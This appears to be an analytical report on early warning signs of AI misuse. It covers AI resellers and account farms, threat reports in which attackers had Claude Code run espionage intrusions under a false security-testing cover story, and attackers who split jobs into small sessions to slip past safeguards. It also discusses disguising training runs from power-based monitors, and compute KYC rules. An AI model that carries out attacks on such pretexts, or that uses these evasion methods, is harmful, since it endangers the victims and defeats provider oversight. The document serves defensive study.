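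The Chinese government's main defence was that distillation is a standard technique. Its officials said this at talks in Chengdu in July, two months before the advisory, when US officials complained about the collection of American models' output. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). After the advisory, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

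The Chinese officials were right that distillation is standard practice, and the US agencies accept this. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies object to the scale and the intent. But standard practice does not explain the false identities or the stolen cards. The account evidence is strong on how the companies got access. It is much weaker on how far that access explains their progress, which people familiar with Chinese developers also attribute to engineering, algorithms and data.

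### One stolen card

The best-known claim that a single precursor revealed an AI-enabled attack concerns a payment card. *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack*, by the security company Recorded Future, follows the card through a series of small transactions. Criminals often check that stolen card details still work by making a tiny or zero-value charge. Recorded Future monitors merchants that card-testing services are known to abuse.

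The card first appeared at such a merchant on 28 September 2025 and again on 10 October. Two more tests followed on 21 October, a pattern that fits a sale in which the buyer checks that the card works. On 22 October somebody tried to use the card for a purchase of about $200 from Anthropic, which detected and blocked the attempt.

Three weeks later Anthropic disclosed the September espionage campaign, in which hackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Recorded Future connected the card to the campaign because the testing service seemed to serve Chinese-speaking criminals and the timing "aligned precisely", but it says it cannot definitively link them.

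The dates are evidence against the kind of link the title suggests. Anthropic reported detecting the campaign in mid-September, about two weeks before the first card test, so the card cannot have paid for access the spies were already using. It could have been part of an attempt to get back in after Anthropic closed their accounts, but it could equally have belonged to a reseller adding to its stock or a petty thief who wanted a subscription. To favour the first explanation, Recorded Future would need to show that attempts to use such cards at Anthropic were unusual in October, but it gives no count for any month.

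The case shows that a stolen card can leave a trail well before anyone tries to use it to pay an AI provider. The card was tested 24 days before the attempted purchase, again 12 days before, and twice the day before. The card's issuer could have seen all four tests. Anthropic could not, although it still stopped the payment. If the issuer had cancelled the card on 28 September, whoever bought it would have needed another one, which would have cost them little.

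The lead time is measured to an attempted payment, and no attack is known to have followed. Recorded Future treats a test at a known merchant as a highly reliable sign that a card has been compromised, which is believable. It also expects most card fraud to remain motivated by personal gain, so a bank that sees such a test has good reason to replace the card but almost none to warn anyone about espionage.

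### Cheap access or an attack?

Most customers of resellers seem to want cheaper access to a model, or access they can't otherwise get. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) lists their motives as lower prices, convenient payment and models that are unavailable in their region. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that American descriptions misread the market, because the few laboratories that Anthropic and the US government write about are part of a much larger trade. This trade operates openly on shopping sites and messaging apps, where Chinese developers can buy Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

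Academic researchers are among the buyers. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers accepted by two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used commercial language models. Of these, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. The team then traced the same services to other projects and found 187 papers that had relied on them, most by authors at institutions in places such as China where access is restricted. Because the sample includes only published researchers, it can't show whether criminals use these resellers, but it does show that reseller use is common among people with no reason to attack anyone. Many of these users also received worse service. On a set of medical questions, one Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers that the team tested.

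Anthropic examined 30 days of Claude use associated with institutions of hostile states, whose researchers often get access through resellers. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had potential military or other harmful uses.

Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone planning an attack, and that 60% of those attackers use a reseller, compared with 3% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, 60 of the 100 attackers would use resellers, and so would about 30,000 other people. Every account flagged by a perfect detector of reseller accounts would be breaking the rules, but only about one in 500 would belong to an attacker. This is true even though attackers in this example are 20 times as likely as other people to use a reseller.

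A provider can close accounts for resale or false registration without knowing anyone's intentions, because both break its terms. Sometimes this stops harm that nobody had recognised from the requests. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps in which about three in four of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. These profiles talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks in April 2026. The company's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. But the company got its access through resellers, and Anthropic notes that its general measures against account abuse often shut down accounts of this kind.

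Closing accounts tells the operator which ones the provider has found, and Alibaba's switch to a second pool suggests that closures may achieve little. Anthropic now tries to trace a network to the organisation behind it before acting against the whole network, instead of banning each account as it turns up. This is better for early warning, but the accounts keep working in the meantime.

A shared account makes tracing harder still. One of Anthropic's cases began with a grant application, written with Claude's help for a state-linked laboratory, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The account had several typical signs of an account farm. It was opened shortly before use with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through IP addresses shared with a farm that Anthropic had already banned. It turned out to be a reseller's relay, through which more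 than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The applicant used it for only about an hour. The sign-up data could have marked the account as suspicious before the first message, but that data described the reseller, so only the requests could distinguish the applicant from the other customers.

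## What AI usage shows before harm is done

When sign-up data describes only a reseller, a provider has to look for the user's purpose in how the account is used. It can examine three layers of usage. Metadata covers facts such as when a request arrived, which account and IP address sent it, and who paid. Traffic shape covers patterns across many requests, including their volume, their similarity, the hours at which they arrive, and how often the model operates external tools such as a web browser or a network scanner. Content is the text of prompts, files and answers. A classifier, a program trained to recognise one kind of text, can check content as it arrives, or another model can condense weeks of it into a summary for an investigator.

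### Misuse indicators

Javadi, Norval and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed monitoring of this kind in 2021, when many commercial AI services offered ready-made models for single tasks such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* defines a misuse indicator as a mechanism that discovers patterns of use worth investigating and alerts the provider. Its designer has to choose between metadata and content, and between studying each customer alone and comparing customers. The designer can search for traits already associated with misuse, or group the data and see which customers stand out.

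The group tried two indicators. The first estimates how many different people appear in the pictures a customer sends to a face-recognition service. The service turns each face into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar lists, so grouping similar lists gives a rough count of people. A camera at an office door that checks the same 40 employees every morning would produce about 40 groups however many pictures it sent, while a camera on a busy street would add a new group for almost every passer-by. The second indicator groups customers by their patterns of use and picks out those that fit no group.

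Javadi and colleagues call the clustering methods promising, which is fair for demonstrations. A high face count would show that a customer is processing a crowd, but airports and apps that sort wedding photographs do that too. Language model providers face the same problem, because an unusual usage pattern doesn't establish a bad purpose.

### What each layer can show

Metadata can give the earliest warning, because an account exists before its first harmful request. Anthropic describes a small Russian freelance team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began work on the swarm in mid-May. Flagging the accounts at sign-up would have given months of warning, but the only obvious reason to flag them was that the team hid its location behind rented servers. The team used eight of its nine accounts only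 for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who checked one at random would probably have found no sign of weapons.

Traffic patterns take longer to emerge, but they can be detected without reading any text. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, using a program that asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 picture prompts. Such regularity could link the accounts even if each had a different name and address. A Kenyan operator ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50 and had Claude make them look like spontaneous opinions. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops, so the pattern could identify the operator's work without showing which of it was political.

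The content of AI conversations shows a user's purpose most directly. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that created social media content and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The code request was preparation, but a marketing agency might make the same request. The accounts also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed the precautions they took to keep the operation secret. These reports were much better evidence than the code request, but they described work that had already begun.

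Checking requests one at a time can miss a job that someone has divided up. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the job over smaller sessions. A Russian procurement manager made mundane requests for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. The scheme became clear only from the manager's briefings to a director, in which the manager described the work as a way around European trade controls.

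A blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell, some with ties to military institutions. The platform had used a service that stores no prompts or answers, which limits what investigators can review. Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days.

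### Ten days in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of an attack from an AI provider's perspective. It covers the campaign that Recorded Future tried to link to a stolen card, run by a group Anthropic labels GTG-1002. According to the paper, investigators spent the ten days after the mid-September detection mapping the campaign, closing accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations. They confirmed a handful of break-ins among the group's roughly 30 targets.

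GTG-1002 had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools through a framework that split each attack into small tasks. The work on a target went through the following stages:

| Stage | Who did what | Before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Human operators entered a target and told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | Claude catalogued the target's systems, login methods and possible weak points | Yes |
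| Finding a way in | Claude looked for flaws, then wrote and tested attack code, and a human approved its use | Yes, until the approval |
| Spreading inside | Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems | No |
| Taking data | Claude sorted the data by intelligence value, and a human approved what to take | No |

About half of these stages were preparation, but they went by quickly. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude took one to four hours to get from the first scan to exploring the victim's internal systems, and a human spent two to ten minutes on review. Even an alarm at the first scan would have given that victim less than four hours' warning. Building the framework presumably took much longer, but Anthropic does not say when the group built it or whether Claude helped. It also does not give the date of the group's first request, so outsiders cannot work out how long the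 campaign ran before anyone noticed.

Each small task looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The traffic was unusual, with several requests per second at the framework's peak and far more data going into the model than text coming out. Anthropic takes this imbalance as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information, which could happen only after a theft. The detection may have protected later targets, but it came too late to warn the first victims.

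An earlier attacker had used a similar cover story. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in a data-extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal kept a standing instruction file that claimed the work was network testing under official contracts. The file also contained attack methods and rules for ranking targets, so a reviewer who read all of it would have had good reason to doubt the claim. Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity after finding the case. Within weeks, GTG-1002 had told Claude a similar story and started its campaign.

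### Watching a phishing domain take shape

An AI provider can sometimes see a phishing domain before the registry receives the order for it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group built AI workflows that researched domain names, registered them, set up the servers behind them, sent the phishing emails and checked for successful break-ins. Human operators intervened mainly to refine the workflows.

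Anthropic's systems processed a classic infrastructure precursor while the attacker was still creating it. They also processed evidence about the intended victims, which registries usually lack. The group used Claude to build target lists for its phishing, and Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations from the group's planning, reconnaissance and live attacks.

In a similar case from the report, a Russian-speaking criminal group automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later operations. An exchange would see one new customer at a time, whereas the AI provider could see the system that created the accounts.

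Anthropic had the evidence but does not report using it to prevent the first attack. The espionage group had already taken mail from at least eight organisations, and Microsoft had described part of its methods in July 2026. Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners but does not say whether any registrar or intended victim received a domain name before the phishing emails went out. In the Dutch DigiD case, the text message went out about six hours after the domain was registered, so a provider that spotted such a domain would need a standing arrangement with the registry to act in time.

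### Three hours from token to takeover

Other attackers leave defenders much less time. Anthropic investigated several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one break-in, they started with a single stolen developer token, a code that lets software log in as that developer, and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a similar case from Google's researchers, where attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass password-theft campaign in under six hours.

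Dutch registry analysts can review a flagged domain the next day and still prevent some harm, but an AI provider that reviewed alerts the next day would be too late for the three-hour and six-hour attacks. Only an automatic block would be fast enough. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now blocks some requests in real time on its most capable models, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data on a large scale.

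The token had already been stolen before the three hours began. One French-speaking member of the ShinyHunters cases used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left in the code. Most of that person's confirmed break-ins began with this search or a similar one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Detecting the search could have given warning well before any of the break-ins, but it could not have identified a victim, because the attacker did not yet know which apps would contain a working key. The search alone would also not have proved malicious intent, since security researchers run similar searches to warn the owners.

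The time available is likely to shrink as attackers automate more of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 16 November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously.

### What 832 banned accounts can tell

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts comes closest to measuring how much of this activity is preparation. It found that 560 of the accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but the figure doesn't distinguish malware written before an account's first break-in from malware written afterward.

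The mix also changed between the first and second halves of the year the study covers. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. If this continues, more of what a provider sees will come from attackers who are already inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Adding the components suits early warning because someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. Cyber risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero.

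The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor predictor of its risk score, with a correlation of only 0.27 across all accounts. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its AI agent chained the stages of an attack together and made decisions along the way.

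The score has not yet been tested as a warning. It includes impact, so GTG-1002's score of 100 partly reflects break-ins that had already happened, and Guru and colleagues caution that scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic could test it fairly by scoring every account on its first week of use alone, then counting how many high-scoring accounts were later used in attacks.

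### How early is early enough?

Anthropic makes its strongest claim to early warning about influence operations, which are secret campaigns to manipulate public debate. Social media platforms usually see an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see the planning. The company says this often lets it disrupt an operation "before it gets off the ground".

The nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report only partly support the claim that AI usage can reveal a campaign before it does harm, because in all nine at least some material had reached the public. A French advertising company registered the domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, and its network opened more than 250 commenting accounts in June and July. By the time Anthropic described the case, the sites had published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic counts this as an early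 disruption because the articles drew little response from real readers. The claim therefore holds if harm begins when a campaign finds an audience, but not if it begins with the first fake article. The report may also omit operations that Anthropic stopped before they published anything, because they seemed less worth describing.

A surveillance case is closer to a warning before harm. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a commercial surveillance company. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets.

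Some preparation becomes irreversible well before an attack. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the service's own machines with its own models, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it. A weapons team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the team asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the team had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In such cases a provider has to act before the user gets what they need from the model, which may be months before anyone gets hurt.

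### The campaigns nobody counted

These cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns the providers missed. Anthropic's September cases are also a selected sample, which it says "aren't typical misuse" and describes as the most notable and novel it has found. The 832 banned accounts are a selected sample as well.

Selection can also distort the percentages. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model and half of them ask for malware. If the provider bans 80% of those who ask for malware and 40% of the rest, it will ban 400 and 200 respectively. Two-thirds of the banned accounts will have asked for malware, although only half of the attackers did. Anthropic's 67% could arise this way, since its classifiers look for malware, among other things.

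The absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable model families. Those models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have used the models without being detected.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Two of the nine influence cases began with outside tips, one from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. Tips like these could provide the missing denominator for a detection rate. If outside investigators independently identified 20 campaigns that used Claude, and Anthropic had already flagged five of them, its detection rate for campaigns of that kind would be about 25%.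 The true rate would probably be lower, because outsiders also tend to find the conspicuous campaigns. Anthropic publishes the tips that led to cases but not the number of outside reports about accounts it had already caught.

Google could run a similar check on break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on both its incident-response work and activity in Gemini, Google's AI model. When a company calls in Google's investigators after an attack, Google could check whether the intruders had used Gemini beforehand and, if so, for how long. That would measure the lead time to the first attack, a figure that providers' case studies almost never give.

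Even a provider that detects misuse well would see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. No provider can monitor models that attackers run on their own machines.

### Testers and students

The number of innocent users whose requests resemble attackers' is also missing. Security testers hired to break into companies' networks and students writing attack code in a lab ask for many of the same things. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker and 67% of attackers ask for malware. For at least half of the accounts that ask for malware to be malicious, no more than about one innocent account in 1,500 could ask for it. The provider has the data to check this, but the 832 banned accounts include no innocent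 users for comparison.

Knowing who a user is does not always show whether their activity is malicious, because some attackers really are testers or students. One attacker in Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. A separate group, based in China, targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Two of its operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job at a security company.

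Anthropic sends some riskier security work through a verification programme so that legitimate defenders can keep using its models. This should help Anthropic distinguish a known company's security testers from an anonymous account that claims to belong to them. It would help less with a real tester who also attacks companies.

Biology raises the same problem. Two researchers in the September report used Claude to study venoms and toxins, for largely medical stated aims, and Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but the researchers were experts studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It banned both researchers for using Claude from countries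 where it does not offer the service, which it could establish without deciding what the toxins were for.

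## Purchases and theft of computing power

If an AI provider closes a toxin researcher's account, the researcher can still download an open-weight model and run it on rented graphics processors. The model's developer then sees none of the requests, and the company renting out the processors may hold the only commercial record of the work. That record can give warning only if a misuse campaign buys an unusual amount of computing power or buys it in an unusual way.

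### One processor or 39,000

Engineers call running a finished model inference. The number of processors it needs depends mainly on memory, because they have to hold all the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 20 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 40 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and just fits on a server with eight H200s.

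Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A fraudster who used the 20-billion-parameter model to write 100,000 messages of 300 tokens each would therefore need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H200 peaks at nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and even at a twentieth of that speed it would finish in under seven hours.

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a new skill. It takes about three times as many operations per token as inference because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter:

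operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, also takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H200 would need about an hour at a third of its peak speed. Real jobs are often this small. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) fine-tuned 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single H200.

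Training a frontier model takes far more computing power. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at a third of peak speed, about 39,000 H200 chips would need 90 days to complete a run of that size.

The table compares these jobs with a threshold that the US government set in November 2026 for renting computing power to Chinese companies. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. The H100 is an older processor with the same peak speed as the H200.

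| Job | H200s | Time | Compared with the US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 100,000 messages with a 20-billion-parameter model | 1 | under 7 hours | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning that model on ten million tokens | 1 | about 1 hour | 0.1% |
| Running a trillion-parameter model | 8 | as long as the customer likes | 1% |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations | 39,000 | 90 days | about 50 times |

Even a training run a tenth as large would be about five times the threshold, so a seller could hardly miss it. But phishing, malware, fake news and surveillance software need only a model that answers requests, perhaps after some fine-tuning. Distillation is the main exception, because a company that copies a rival's model still has to train its own. Otherwise, a misuse campaign will probably rent about as much computing power as a student or a small start-up.

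### What the seller can see

A cloud provider knows who opened the account, how they paid, which processors they rented and for how long. It can measure how much data moves in and out, and often how hard the processors are working. It doesn't normally read the customer's data.

For the fraudster with 100,000 messages, the record would show a new customer who rented one processor for an evening, downloaded 40 gigabytes from a public library of models, and sent out a small amount of text. A student's project could leave the same record. A domain name can reveal its purpose, as the ones containing "DigiD" did, but a processor rental does not show what the processor is for.

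The clues that expose account farming, such as a stolen card or a device that has already opened thirty accounts, are just as suspicious at a cloud provider. They are signs of payment fraud or false identities, so they do not identify a buyer who pays with their own card.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried to learn more from the processors' physical behaviour. Most of them want to help governments verify compliance with rules on large training runs, so they mainly ask whether a processor is training a model.

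Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's processors report with no overhead, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 jobs, such as training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier on features such as average power and how regularly power rises and falls.

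The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, a 98.9% detection rate, a 3.06% false-positive rate and 97.4% precision. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types of processor and tested it on a ninth, its accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99%.

The precision figure depends on the test set, in which 62% of runs were training. If one job in a hundred at a cloud provider were training, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%. The classifier also labels 30-second stretches that start every 15 seconds, so a customer who rents a processor for a week produces about 40,000 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, an innocent customer would set off more than 1,200 alarms. Errors would probably cluster in a few kinds of job that are hard to classify, so a provider could act only on sustained alarms.

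Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the machine. They clamped a probe around the processor's power cable and recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second samples. In each training step, the model makes predictions, and the processor works out how to correct them and then updates the parameters. The processor briefly draws less power during the update, apparently because memory speed limits this stage, and the dip makes training recognisable. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

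The probe matters most when the suspect owns the machines, because an owner could forge the processor's readings. A cloud customer has much less control over the machine. The probe's drawback is that an inspector needs access to the building and probably has to stay there.

Both teams also tested disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, once trained on other disguises, caught three of four new ones at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule that looks for the quiet moment. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. Rahman and Tajdari went further and gave the simulated evader access to the classifier's inner workings, and detection of unfamiliar disguises of this kind fell to between 43% and 87%.

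Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was much better at detecting disguised jobs that ran on several processors, catching at least 99.6% of them. The processors have to exchange data constantly, which gives the classifier more signals to analyze. Detection is most reliable for large jobs, which a seller would notice anyway, and least reliable for single-processor jobs, which are the most relevant to misuse.

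Other methods are also designed for large sites. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the operator declares what its processors are doing, and a detector trained only on that job flags anything that looks different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a whole site's power use for the steady rhythm of a training run, but its tests use simulated data. Training and inference do draw power differently in real data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud facilities where training left about 3% of the available power spare at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference.

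None of this separates harmful inference from harmless inference. Rahman and Tajdari mention WAVE, a system that distinguished families of inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but its measurement software makes jobs run 13 to 54 times as long. Even without that slowdown, a model would perform the same operations whether it was writing phishing messages or a shop's newsletters.

### Asking customers who they are

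Even when a customer's computing work reveals little, a provider can check who is paying for it, as banks must do under know-your-customer rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require similar checks from companies that sell computing power. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. A threshold, adjusted over time, would limit the scheme to customers who might be developing frontier models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the scheme would not address every AI risk.

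*Governing through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), proposes a wider role for cloud providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari). To act as verifiers, providers would have to know what kind of work a customer is doing, so classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's matter to the proposal. Without such classifiers, a customer could also stay under a threshold by splitting one training run among several providers.

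In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule would also have set minimum standards for these checks and required providers and their resellers to certify every year that they complied (Akin, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*). Providers would have had to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). The department could then have blocked or restricted particular customers (Wilson Sonsini, *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*).

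The identity checks had no minimum rental size, so they would have covered a foreign fraudster renting a single processor. They might have deterred some fraudsters and helped investigators link accounts afterwards. But verifying a customer's name would not have shown that the customer planned a crime, and a criminal with a convincing false identity would have passed.

### Objections from the industry

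Cloud companies accepted the proposal's aim more readily than its method. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged its national security purpose. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, urged the department to refine the proposal before imposing any new requirements.

One of its complaints was that the definition of a cloud product had no coherent scope. A threshold like Egan and Heim's would address this by excluding most customers and services, but it would also exclude nearly everyone who might use a model for fraud or hacking. To get early warning of that kind of misuse, a government would have to check small customers, and most of the burden would fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

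The i2Coalition also argued that the proposal did not make clear what an adequate "risk-based" identity programme would involve. Egan and Heim had asked for clear requirements and guidance for the same reason, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

A third complaint was that a company selling through resellers may have details only for the reseller, not the customer. The proposal addressed this by extending the duties to resellers. That could work for established businesses, but it would do little about anonymous ones, like most of the resellers Zhang and colleagues found selling access to AI models.

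Finally, the i2Coalition wanted the department to promote industry-vetted abuse-prevention programmes before it introduced the rule. However, criminals can go to a seller that hasn't joined. Nosyk and colleagues found far fewer malicious domain registrations where sellers set strict conditions on who could buy. This evidence also weakens the case for a purely American rule, because anyone who wanted to avoid it could use a foreign cloud company.

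### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Commerce Department does not seem to have completed the 2024 rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives the rule's status as "processing consultation" and lists no step after public comments closed on 29 April 2024.

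The government has since turned to export controls. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that these controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced processors could therefore rent them in a third country. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

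Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced processors to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up over all the processors. A processor's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Linked data centres count as one.

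Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for the industry.

This rule has a different purpose from the 2024 proposal, which dealt with malicious use of cloud services by any foreign customer. A Chinese fraud group renting eight H200s would use about 1% of the threshold, and a group from an unlisted country could rent any number. The rule does encourage providers to learn who their largest customers are, because a licence can depend on where a customer's parent company is based. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, conditions on some chip exports go further and require the buyer to screen remote users with "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures.

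*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that smaller cloud companies must now give Nvidia lists of their customers and each one's needs before they receive processors. Nvidia declined to comment. Such lists may help Nvidia find a large Chinese customer behind a small cloud company, but the company could easily leave out a fraudster who rents one processor for an evening.

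The Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, comes closer to early warning. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers would still have to notice something suspicious first, which is hard when a customer rents one processor and pays the bill.

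### Models that run at home

Some misuse never involves a cloud provider. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card sold to consumers, has 32 gigabytes of memory. The largest model that Gargiulo and Kulp tested would take up about 11 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it would fit easily. The sale would look ordinary to the shop because the card is popular with gamers. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals to govern AI through computing power generally leave out consumer hardware.

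Open-weight models are the largest gap in this kind of early warning. The site that hosts a model's files can record who downloads them, but most downloaders have harmless purposes, and the site has no record of copies passed from one person to another. The rest of the campaign remains visible, because a phisher who writes every message on a home computer still needs a domain name, a server and a way to send the messages.

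### Switching on AI in someone else's account

Attackers who need more computing power than they have can steal it. A stolen cloud credential may let an intruder use the models the cloud company hosts, or start processors and run a different model on them. As with a stolen API key, the account belongs to a real customer, so any identity check would have verified the victim.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intrusion from Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report. The intruder used an exposed GitHub access token to get into a company's cloud environment. They then switched on enterprise AI services, installed tools for reaching models, started new machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics processors to keep the unauthorised work going.

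Each of these actions can leave an entry in the account's administrative records. A company that has never used AI normally has no such entries, so a victim of this kind can notice the change without a sophisticated detector. Detection is harder for the cloud provider because it sees many companies adopt AI for legitimate reasons.

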